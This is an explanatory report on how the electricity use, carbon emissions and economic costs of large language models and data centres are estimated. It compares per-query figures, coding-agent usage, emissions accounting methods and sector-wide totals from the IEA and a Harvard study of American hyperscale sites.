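# The economic and environmental costs of large language models compared with other drivers of consumption and emissions

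## What costs are attributed to language models, and how are they counted?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or actions in response to requests. The best-known LLM products are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. LLMs run in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night, much of it from plants that burn coal or natural gas. Critics blame LLMs for carbon emissions, air pollution, heavy water use, higher household electricity bills, and a widening gap between the people who own the technology and the people whose work it replaces. Others answer that these costs are small compared with those of ordinary consumption.

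Published estimates of the emissions from a single query can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for companies that want to report the emissions of the AI services they buy. The estimates depend on what each analyst includes, which provider they look at and what they assume about the electricity.

### From a request to a power plant

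When someone types a question into a chatbot, their phone sends the text over the internet to a data centre. Software there may run the text through a small model that screens for misuse, then choose which model will answer. That model runs on accelerators, often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. It produces the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes more computing, so longer answers generally use more energy. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, as distinct from training. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can make from five to more than fifty model calls for one request.

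The accelerators are only part of the load. Ordinary processors, memory and network cards sit beside them, and operators keep spare machines switched on for busy hours. The building also needs cooling and equipment to convert the power. Operators summarise this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers brings another quarter of a kilowatt-hour for everything else. (A 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours, or Wh, in an hour. A kilowatt-hour, kWh, is 1,000 Wh, and a terawatt-hour, TWh, is a billion kWh.)

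Most data centres take their power from the grid, where electricity from many plants mixes and nobody can trace it back to a particular plant. Analysts therefore estimate emissions from the carbon intensity of the electricity supply. Maji, Hanafy and colleagues, in *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads*, define a data centre's operational emissions as C = E × I, where E is the energy it uses and I is the carbon intensity of its electricity, in grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Carbon intensity is high on grids that run mostly on coal and low on those that run mostly on hydropower. Some operators now burn gas on site instead of using the grid, and average grid figures don't include that generation.

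Two large costs arise before a user types a question. The first is training, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers on a large cluster of chips. The second is manufacturing, which includes mining the metals, making the chips and servers, and constructing the building that houses them. Emissions from manufacturing are called embodied emissions. Analysts spread these upfront costs over the use that follows. If training a model emitted 10,000 tonnes of CO2 and the model answered 10 billion requests before its developer retired it, training would add one gram of CO2 to each request's total. If the model answered one billion requests, training would add ten grams to each.

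Those numbers are invented, because developers of frontier models do not publish how much use their models get over their lifetimes. In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training accounts for between 32% and 56% of a company's footprint from using a frontier model, depending mostly on the assumed lifetime use. There is also no agreement on what counts as training. The final run uses a minority of a developer's research computing, and the rest goes to experiments, failed runs and smaller trial versions, which few estimates include.

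Emissions from manufacturing hardware, known as embodied emissions, get even less attention. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites estimates that they made up 22% of development emissions for the LLM BLOOM and 11% of total emissions for Mistral AI's Large 2. These shares are large enough to be worth counting, but most per-query figures probably leave them out.

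### What sits inside what

LLMs are one kind of AI. Other kinds recommend videos, recognise faces or forecast the weather. AI is one use of data centres, which also handle web services, streaming, file storage and company software. Data centres are one consumer of electricity, and electricity generation is one source of emissions, alongside vehicles, boilers, furnaces and farms.

Gabbatiss (2025), in *AI*, a set of charts for the climate news site Carbon Brief, puts AI at around 5–15% of data centres' power use in recent years and reports that it could reach 35–50% by 2030. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates that all data centres together used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 (IEA, 2026). Electricity grids produce about a quarter of global emissions, so data centres would account for roughly 0.4%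 of the total, close to the 0.5% of CO2 emissions that Gabbatiss reports.

Headlines about "AI's electricity use" often rest on figures for all data centres, and researchers frequently have no separate figures for AI. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 of the largest American sites and could not separate AI from other computing, because operators do not publish what each building is doing. Other accounts make the opposite mistake and treat the energy of one short chat reply as the footprint of the industry. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple text query would take less than 1% of current data centre consumption, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, but video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times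 more energy per query.

Some emissions also fall outside these nested totals. Chip factories and copper mines emit carbon outside the data centre, so a count of data centre electricity omits their emissions even if it covers every server in the world.

### Damage and transfer

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not in its price. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 kWh for $80, a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 to generate it, and each tonne does $200 of damage through heat, floods and lost harvests. The purchase then causes $80 of damage that neither the plant nor the data centre pays for, so its full cost is $160. If the computing is worth $120 to a customer, the sale still goes ahead, and the customer gains $40 while everyone else loses $80. An $80 tax on the purchase would stop that sale but still allow one worth $200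 to the customer.

The $200 in this example represents the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of CO2. Economists call the total monetary value of the harm from an industry's air pollution and greenhouse gases its gross external damages.

Some of the costs that people complain of are not damage in this sense. When soot from a power plant gives someone a heart attack, nobody else gains the health that person lost, but the extra money paid on a higher electricity bill goes to someone else. Economists call this a transfer. If a cluster of data centres makes power scarcer in a region and the price rises by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, households that buy 10 billion kWh a year pay $50 million more, and the owners of existing power plants collect $50 million more. The households are poorer, but the region as a whole is not, apart from some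 loss where families heat or cool their homes less than they would like.

Cost shifting means charging one group of electricity customers for investment made mainly to serve another. It involves both a resource cost and a transfer. If a utility builds a $100 million power line for a data centre and recovers $30 million of it from other customers, the steel and labour still cost $100 million. The $30 million is a transfer from those customers to the data centre, and adding it to the $100 million would count it twice.

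A transfer can still be unfair. When people say that AI widens inequality, they have in mind payments from poor households to profitable companies. Climate and health damage falls only if somebody emits less, but a transfer can be undone while the data centre keeps running. One way is a large-load tariff, an electricity price schedule designed to make very large customers pay for the capacity built for them. Transfers can also benefit households, because in a system with spare power plants, a big new customer spreads the fixed costs more widely and may lower other people's bills.

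### One data centre, four carbon footprints

Companies mostly report emissions under the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard-setting body, which sort them into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own chimneys and vehicles, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 everything else in its supply chain. The same tonne can be Scope 1 for the power plant, Scope 2 for the data centre and Scope 3 for the firm that pays for the chatbot, so adding their reports together would count it three times. Published assessments of AI rarely quantify Scope 3, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

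Calculating emissions within the scopes also requires a choice between attributional and marginal accounting. Attributional accounting assigns a user a proportional share of the emissions of the grid that serves it. Guidi and colleagues use this method, assuming that a plant that generates 10% of a region's electricity also supplies 10% of the power that data centres in the region use. Marginal accounting, which the Protocol calls consequential, counts only the emissions that would not occur if the electricity were not used. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts* (2025) explains that when demand changes, only particular plants, the ones "on the margin", raise or lower their output, and that which plants these are varies with the hour and the season.

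Attributional accounting can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average mix of the local grid. The market-based method uses electricity contracts, so a company can subtract clean power it has bought, often as certificates that a wind or solar farm sells separately from its electricity.

A hypothetical data centre's computers use 80 million kWh a year. With a PUE of 1.25, the whole site draws 100 million kWh. The company holds clean-power certificates for 80 million kWh. The grid emits an average of 400 grams of CO2 per kWh, or 500 grams excluding the clean power that customers have claimed. The gas plants that respond to extra demand emit 450 grams per kWh.

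| How the analyst counts | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 100 million kWh × 400 g | 40,000 |
| Market-based | 80 million kWh × 0 g, plus 20 million × 500 g | 10,000 |
| Marginal, certificates bought from an old hydroelectric dam | 100 million kWh × 450 g | 45,000 |
| Marginal, contract that gets a new wind farm built | 45,000 t, minus 80 million kWh × 450 g | 9,000 |

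The building is the same in every row. Without certificates, the market-based report would count all 100 million kWh at 500 grams each, for a total of 50,000 tonnes. The dam would have run anyway, so buying its certificates lowers the reported total by 40,000 tonnes without reducing actual emissions. The wind farm would not have existed without the contract, so if its output displaces gas, the company can fairly claim the reduction in emissions.

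Real certificates fall anywhere between the examples of the dam and the wind farm. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* gives the example of a building in California, which under current rules can match its night-time use with certificates for daytime generation in Texas. A proposal to make large organisations match their use hour by hour, with generators that could plausibly deliver to their grid, drew low support in a public consultation. In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board called for further work on several alternatives, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The outcome matters a good deal because data centre companies have signed renewable power contracts equivalent to almost half the sector's consumption.

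The right row depends on the question. Location-based figures suit the question of what share of today's emissions belongs to data centres, because the shares of all users add up to the total. They are a poor guide to how emissions would change if people used LLMs less. For changes, the Protocol recommends marginal rates, as *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) points out in explaining its choice of method. Marginal rates, however, depend on the period considered. Over an afternoon the marginal source may be an existing gas plant, while over ten years it is whatever utilities decide to build, and estimates of that long-run rate are contested and rare in practice.

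### What each side has to show

One side holds that people should avoid LLMs, or that governments should curb them, because of their energy use, their fossil fuels and their effect on inequality. Schön and colleagues make a version of this case about AI in general. They argue that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while the benefits go to a few rich actors, and they want developers to pass an assessment weighing social benefit against environmental and justice costs before they release a model. Personal abstention is a separate proposal, and someone can favour either without the other. For curbs or abstention to be worthwhile on these grounds, roughly four things have to be true:

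1. The harm comes from LLMs, and not from the streaming and company software that share the buildings.
2. It is real damage or an unfair transfer, and it remains after subtracting any emissions that AI saves elsewhere and adding enabled emissions, the ones that occur because AI helped someone produce or consume more, for example by raising oil output.
3. Using LLMs less reduces it. If a million people stop and the operator sells the freed computing time to other customers, emissions stay where they were.
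4. What people would give up is worth less than the harm avoided, and no cheaper remedy is on offer.

The other side holds that these costs are small beside other consumption and that curbing LLMs is a poor way to reduce them. It can point to the IEA's view that energy policies and technologies matter far more for energy demand than any economic growth AI might bring. It has its own list to defend:

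1. The costs are small with everything in the count, including training, manufacture and long agent tasks as well as the short chat reply.
2. They stay small as use grows, despite the rebound effect, the part of an efficiency saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use.
3. A share of the world total is the right test. Data centres produce about half a percent of global CO2 but use 26% of the electricity in Virginia, and people who live near a gas turbine breathe the local air.
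4. Better policies exist and governments will adopt them. A carbon tax that no parliament passes reduces nothing.

Inequality fits poorly in both lists. Running a data centre entirely on new wind power would not change the arguments about jobs and ownership, and neither would a carbon tax.

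## How much energy and carbon does one use of a language model take?

A short text reply from a mainstream chatbot takes about 0.3 Wh of electricity. Several groups have reached roughly the same figure by different methods. At 370 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, close to the American average, one reply emits about a tenth of a gram of CO2. A programmer who spends the day directing coding agents can use thousands of times as much electricity as a single short reply.

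### One second of one chip

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI published a simple calculation based on GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. The group estimated how long one chip must work to write one answer.

1. **Arithmetic.** GPT-4o probably uses about 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token it writes, and each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations. A reply of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, therefore takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations.
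2. **Chip time.** Nvidia's H100, the GPU that Epoch AI assumes, can do 989 trillion operations a second, so the reply needs 0.1 seconds at full speed. Chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes they reach 10% of full speed, which makes it one second.
3. **Power.** An H100 and its share of the server and the cooling can draw up to 1,500 watts. In this kind of work it draws about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
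4. **Energy.** One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the reply takes 0.29 Wh.

Most of these inputs are educated guesses, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size or the efficiency of its servers. Epoch AI tested the 10% assumption against prices for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download. Generating a million tokens would cost about $0.22 in rented H100 chips if they ran at full speed, but companies that host the model charged about $3.50 on average. These companies compete on price and probably earn thin margins, so the gap suggests that they need more than ten times the ideal number of chips.

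Epoch AI's estimate assumes a 500-token reply, nearly twice the average of between 260 and 270 tokens in a large dataset of chatbot conversations. Other plausible assumptions give estimates as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh.

### Why the older figure was ten times higher

Before this, the usual figure was 3 Wh per query, often accompanied by the claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. The search figure comes from Google and dates from 2009. The ChatGPT figure comes from the researcher Alex de Vries, whose 2023 estimate assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query, on older A100 chips running at maximum power. Few replies reach 2,000 tokens, which is about 1,500 words. Epoch AI assumed a quarter of the output, a newer chip, a somewhat smaller model and 70% of peak power, and it considers the length of the reply the most important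 difference.

Some measurements also came out high because they were made on research machines that processed requests one at a time. Luccioni and colleagues measured about 4 Wh per query for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on such a system handling 558 requests an hour. Commercial services process several requests at once on the same chip, so the requests share its power. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a Microsoft study published in *Joule* in 2026, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues calculate that estimates which ignore such practices are 4 to 20 times too high.

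### What the main estimates include

Google is the only frontier developer to have published a per-prompt energy figure with a full method. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that serve the Gemini app and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of that, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion together 0.02 Wh. The total includes the smaller models that classify and route each prompt, but excludes training, the internet beyond Google's network, and the user's phone. When the team imitated a typical benchmark by counting only the accelerators in its most efficient data centres, the figure was 0.10 Wh.

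The date of an estimate matters as much as its boundary. The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mainly because the models became more efficient. (*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 47-fold, but that is Google's figure for emissions from electricity, which also reflects cleaner power contracts.) The 33-fold fall implies that the median prompt took about 8 Wh in May 2024. So the 3 Wh figure may not have been too high for its time, even if de Vries was wrong about the length of a typical chat.

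OpenAI's figure is harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 essay that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He gave no method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the figure includes cooling or idle machines, which models it covers, or whether "average" means the mean or the median.

The Microsoft team estimated the energy used per query from the speed at which an H100 server produces tokens, the server's power draw and the data center's energy overhead. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, it found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Mytton explains in *Energy use of AI inference* that this figure assumes a typical reply of 300 tokens and comes from three openly available models. The *Joule* study gives 0.31 Wh for a typical query and 3.91 Wh for a long one, but Oviedo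 and colleagues give 0.34 and 4.32 Wh on Microsoft's website.

*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the energy use of 30 commercial models from outside the companies, by timing the models' replies. An eight-GPU server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If it runs at about half of that and eight requests share it, each request accounts for roughly 0.65 kilowatts, or 0.73 with the building's overhead. A two-second reply then uses 0.4 Wh, close to the paper's figure of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query. The result depends heavily on how many requests share the server, which only the operator knows. For a medium-length Gemini prompt, the same method gives 1.6 to 2.2 Wh, several times what Google measured.

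| Estimate | What it describes | Wh | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 500-token GPT-4o reply | 0.3 | Training, chip manufacture |
| Altman | Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Not stated |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | Training, outside networks, users' devices |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 300-token reply from a large open model | 0.31 | Training, images, video, agents |
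| Jegham and colleagues | 300-token GPT-4o reply | 0.42 | Training, idle machines |

Calculations and Google's own measurements agree closely enough that a tenfold error is unlikely for short text replies in 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence about 2026, and newer disclosures are scarce. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which draws on data up to June 2026, found that Google was still the only frontier developer to publish figures per prompt. The French developer Mistral AI reported 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent for a 400-token reply in July 2025, as Willison noted at the time. That is more than ten times Google's figure, even when Google's electricity is counted at the average for its local grids. Mistral's summary does not show how much of the gap comes from less efficient serving and how much from counting more emissions.

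The consultancy Sustainable AI Group launched its *CLEER Dashboard* in September 2026 to estimate the energy use of closed models, which outsiders cannot meter. Its analysts measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. They match each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, and estimate its energy use from the measured power curves. The estimates include idle capacity, cooling and the manufacture of the hardware. The dashboard's settings are worth checking before quoting its carbon figures, because by default it assumes on-site gas generation at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour.

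### What a median hides

Google's team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app, ranked the models by that average, and found the one that served the middle prompt. It used that model's average as the energy of the "median prompt", rather than sorting individual prompts by energy.

Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 60 go to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, 35 go to a larger model that uses 0.5 Wh, and five go to a reasoning model that uses 10 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is about 0.8 Wh. If five prompts move from the larger model to the reasoning model, the mean rises to about 1.3 Wh and the median stays the same.

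Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would make the mean unstable. The median is a fair way to describe a typical user, but a service's total electricity use is the number of prompts multiplied by the mean, which Google did not publish. In the Microsoft study, a billion queries at the median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kWh). The study's estimate for a billion queries is 0.7 GWh, probably because a minority of energy-intensive queries raises the mean. If one query in ten is a long reasoning task, the estimate rises to 1.7 GWh.

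### Long documents, reasoning and video

When a model reads a long document, it relates each token to the others, and with the standard method this work grows with the square of the document's length. Epoch AI estimates that a query uses 2.5 Wh with a 10,000-token input, about the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh with 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. The service uses this energy once per conversation, because it stores the results of the reading and reuses them for later questions. Developers have also found ways to process long inputs with less computation, although outsiders don't know which companies use them.

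Reasoning models write long working before they answer, much of it hidden from the user. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the typical output from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy estimate rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, and half of the estimates fell between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. Epoch AI put five questions to OpenAI's early reasoning models and got about 2.5 times as many tokens as from GPT-4o. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites the AI Energy Score benchmark, in which reasoning took about 30 times the energy of ordinary replies on average and 113 times in the worst case. That benchmark runs requests one at a time, so its ratios are more useful than its absolute numbers. Jegham and colleagues get the highest figure for a single exchange, over 33 Wh, for a 10,000-token prompt to the reasoning models o3 or DeepSeek-R1.

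There is no comparable estimate for video. Google's figure and the Microsoft study cover only text. The IEA estimates that a video takes hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, which would be anywhere from about 30 Wh to several hundred Wh per clip, too wide a range for an annual estimate. Most people who ask a chatbot for a video are also using a separate video model, so that energy counts toward AI in general rather than LLMs.

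### Coding agents

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated that a heavy user of coding agents gets through the equivalent of 4,400 typical queries a day. The estimate, which Willison (2026) reported in January 2026, is based on logs of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Agents are so different from chats because the model processes much more text. Claude Code sends the model almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before the user types anything. The model then reads files and runs commands, and after each step the software sends it the whole conversation again. In the logs, Couch's median session had only five messages from the user but 24 requests to the model, and it processed about 592,000 tokens.

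Couch calculated energy use from token counts, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input, or about 390 Wh per million input tokens. Couch assumed that energy use follows the same ratios as Anthropic's prices, which are five times as high for output tokens as for input tokens, and a tenth as high for tokens that the model has already processed and stored. By this estimate, the median session used 41 Wh. The median day, with two or three agents running side by side for several hours, used 1,300 Wh, equal to about 4,400 queries at 0.3 Wh each, and cost $15 to $20 at Anthropic's prices.

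Couch calls this "napkin math", and the assumptions are shaky. Prices reflect business strategy as well as energy, and the 40 Wh figure is for GPT-4o, while Couch mostly used Claude Opus 4.5. However, if all of Anthropic's customers used as much energy per dollar as Couch, the company's revenue of about $10 billion a year would have implied around 85 megawatts for inference, which is reassuringly consistent with an Epoch AI analyst's separate estimate of at least 80.

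A larger set of logs gives a higher estimate. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026), Zeke Hausfather of the payments company Stripe counted 1,138 prompts typed into Claude Code over eight weeks. They led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His central estimate is that this used 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day, with 11 kWh on the heaviest day.

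The model wrote only 0.4% of those tokens, and 96% were stored context that the agent re-read. The eight-week total therefore depends heavily on how much energy it takes to re-read a stored token, which Hausfather assumed was 10% of the energy for a new one. Assuming 1% would lower the total to about 70 kWh, and assuming 25% would raise it to about 330 kWh. Only the developers know the true percentage.

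Couch and Hausfather both describe themselves as heavy users, and their median sessions differ about 15-fold (41 and 600 Wh), so neither is representative of the average coding-agent user. Mytton argues that energy per query is becoming a weak unit for this reason, and that analysts should measure energy per completed task. An agent that uses 100 Wh to fix a bug on its first attempt would then compare well with one that uses 40 Wh per attempt and fails three times.

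### Adding training and hardware

None of the energy figures so far includes training. According to Epoch AI, training a model like GPT-4o used 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 GWh. ChatGPT's users were sending a billion messages a day at the time. If one model had answered all of them for a year, its training would have added 0.13 Wh to each. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a much lower estimate of 7.2 GWh and about 3,100 tonnes of CO2 for GPT-4, which Epoch AI considers similar in scale. That would add only 0.02 Wh to each message.

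Both estimates cover one training run and leave out the experiments that led up to it. Using training's share of the whole sector's energy is a way around this. Masley, in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, puts training new models at about 40% of American AI energy use. The 0.3 Wh is then 60% of the total per use, which comes to 0.5 Wh. Rottenberg and colleagues report an older split from Facebook, for machine learning of all kinds, with 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. That would make the total 0.43 Wh.

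Carbon estimates are more uncertain than energy estimates. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* spreads 10,000 tonnes of training emissions over an assumed 100 trillion tokens. This gives a tenth of a gram per 1,000 tokens, as much as the emissions from the electricity for a short reply. In the paper's worked example, training makes up 83% of the footprint if the model handles 10 trillion tokens over its life and 5% if it handles 1,000 trillion.

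An attributional figure for one prompt should include a share of the energy and carbon from training, but a marginal figure should leave training out because one more prompt requires no more of it. This distinction weakens over several years, since companies train new models partly because they expect people to use them.

Making the chips and servers adds less carbon than running them. Google puts it at 0.010 grams per prompt, a figure that also includes its small direct emissions. Its total of 0.03 grams is market-based and counts electricity at 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. A location-based count, at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, raises the total to about 0.09 grams and lowers the hardware share from about 30% to 11%. Masley estimates total emissions of 0.28 grams for a ChatGPT prompt, assuming a hardware share of 4% and that American data centres use electricity 48% more carbon-intensive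 than the national average.

### Two users over a year

Someone who sends a chatbot 20 typical prompts a day, at 0.3 Wh each, uses 6 Wh a day, or about 2.2 kWh a year. Generating that electricity emits 0.8 kg of CO2 a year at 370 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Someone who works with coding agents as heavily as Couch uses 4,400 × 0.3 Wh = 1,320 Wh a day. Over 365 days this comes to about 480 kWh and 180 kg of CO2, about 220 times as much as the chatbot user. The table adds Hausfather's usage as a higher case and shows how emissions depend on the carbon intensity of the electricity. The 94 grams per kWh is Google's average after its clean power contracts, and the 640 grams per kWh is for on-site gas generation.

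| User | kWh a year | kg CO2 at 94 g/kWh | kg CO2 at 370 g/kWh | kg CO2 at 640 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 typical prompts a day | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Coding agents, at Couch's rate | 480 | 45 | 180 | 310 |
| Coding agents, at Hausfather's rate | 1,100 | 100 | 410 | 700 |

Hausfather's own annual figure is 370 kg because it uses a slightly lower average of 341 grams per kWh. None of these totals includes training or hardware. Adding Masley's allowance for training, at 370 grams per kWh, raises the chatbot user's total to 3.7 kWh and 1.4 kg, and the heavy agent user's to about 800 kWh and 300 kg. Few programmers work every day, however, and over 240 working days Couch's rate comes to about 320 kWh and 120 kg, excluding training.

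## How much electricity and carbon does the whole sector use?

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects that to roughly double by 2030. These totals cover all data centre work, not only AI. LLMs almost certainly account for less than half of the 2025 figure, though nobody has measured their share directly.

### The world total

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of about 70 TWh. Total electricity use grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Other users accounted for more than nine tenths of the total increase. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which companies design around AI chips, rose 50%.

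Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that consumption at AI-focused sites would triple. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The two projections imply growth of 14% to 16% a year, a little slower than in 2025.

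These growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much electricity AI-focused sites used in 2025. If they had accounted for the whole 70 TWh increase, a 50% rise would have taken them from 140 to 210 TWh, so they used at most about 210 TWh unless other data centres used less electricity than the year before. Working back from 2030 gives a lower figure. Gabbatiss reports that AI could take 35–50% of data centre power by then. If it does, and its consumption triples between 2025 and 2030, it used 110 to 160 TWh in 2025. LLMs used only part of AI's total.

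The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies roughly 180 million tonnes today. It expects their electricity use to double by 2030, so it assumes that the power will get cleaner.

*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, from the insurer Allianz, puts the sector's emissions at 286 million tonnes in 2025, 57% above the IEA's figure. About two thirds of the gap is the 66 million tonnes that Allianz adds for making hardware and constructing buildings. Most of the rest comes from Allianz's higher estimate for electricity, 218 million tonnes. Divided by the IEA's consumption figure, that is about 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 375 for the IEA's own emissions estimate. A reasonable range for all data centres in 2025 is therefore 180 to 220 million tonnes for electricity alone, with hardware and construction adding perhaps another third.

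### 403 American data centres

The most detailed count for any country comes from a study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues at Harvard, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. It covers hyperscale data centres, the largest class. The team had to compile its own list of these centres because no public one exists (Dominici, 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*).

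The team began with 675 sites from a commercial directory and kept the 403 whose buildings it could confirm and measure. The directory listed the power capacity of 397, and a statistical model estimated capacity for the other six from floor area, climate and region. The team then multiplied each site's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an assumed average load.

The average load is the least certain number in the study, because operators don't publish it. Engineers size a site's electrical equipment for the hottest day and for servers that may arrive later, so the site usually draws far less than its maximum. The central case assumes an average load of 58% of that maximum, which gives 82 TWh for the year to April 2025, about 1.8% of American electricity. Loads between 48% and 70% give 68 to 99 TWh.

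Finally, the team applied its attributional method to each regional grid. About 54% of the electricity came from fossil fuels (38% from gas and 15% from coal), 21% from nuclear plants and 25% from renewables. Generating it emitted 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, or 21 to 31 million across the range of loads. The last peer-reviewed estimate for such sites, which used 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes.

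Demand is very concentrated geographically. Virginia has 142 of the sites, which use about 21 TWh, and Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together account for more than half of the total. In Ireland, a more extreme case, data centres used 7.7 TWh in 2025, or 23% of the country's electricity, according to Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026). In places like these, a single industry can decide what the grid operator builds next, which a national or global percentage doesn't show.

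### Why an earlier version gave 45 million tonnes

A June 2026 draft of the Harvard study estimated emissions at about 45 million tonnes, nearly 75% more than the published figure. Both versions give the same figures for electricity use and fuel mix, so the difference comes entirely from carbon intensity. The draft used 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the published total implies about 314.

The lower number is consistent with the fuel mix. American gas plants emit roughly 440 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal plants roughly 1,050, so a supply that is 38% gas and 15% coal averages about 325 grams, or some 27 million tonnes for 82 TWh. An average of 545 grams would require the fossil-fuelled part of the supply to emit about 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would mean that nearly all of it was coal.

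The draft probably applied emission rates for fuel-burning plants to all the electricity. It lists 536 grams per kilowatt-hour for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of Ohio, and labels the figure a combustion intensity. Such a rate excludes nuclear, wind and hydroelectric output, so applying it to every kilowatt-hour treats clean power as if it came from coal and gas. Applying the draft's 545 grams only to the 54% of electricity from fossil fuels would have given 24 million tonnes.

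The correction also reverses the draft's finding that hyperscale data centres use dirtier electricity than the American average. Their electricity is slightly cleaner, at 314 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour against 370. The draft put 90% of their demand on grids dirtier than the national average, whereas Dominici now gives about a quarter. Masley's estimate of 0.28 grams of CO2 per ChatGPT prompt assumed electricity 48% dirtier than average, and it falls below 0.2 grams without that assumption. The group's earlier paper probably needs the same adjustment. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) attributed 105 million tonnes to 2,132 American data centres of all sizes, also on the basis that their electricity was 48% dirtier than average.

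The published total is incomplete because its 403 sites used only about two thirds of the roughly 120 TWh that IEA figures imply for all American hyperscale sites. American data centres of every size used roughly 200 TWh in 2024. If that electricity had the same carbon intensity as the electricity used by the 403 sites, it caused about 63 million tonnes of emissions. The study counts location-based emissions, and its power plant data may miss generators on the data centres' own land.

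In the Associated Press story *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026), outside experts call the study's conclusions realistic, and Dominici compares the emissions with those of Michigan or a small European country. Denmark is a fair match, but Michigan emits several times as much CO2 as the data centers and is comparable only in electricity.

### Announced projects and likely ones

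Forecasts of the sector's growth differ mostly in whether they include all announced projects or only those that suppliers can equip. In August 2026 companies had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to connect 474 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) of new load, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Techstrong. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the world's data centres drew an average of 55 GW in 2025 and would draw about 110 GW in 2030 on the IEA's projections. The data centres in the Texas queue add up to nearly four times the 2030 figure.

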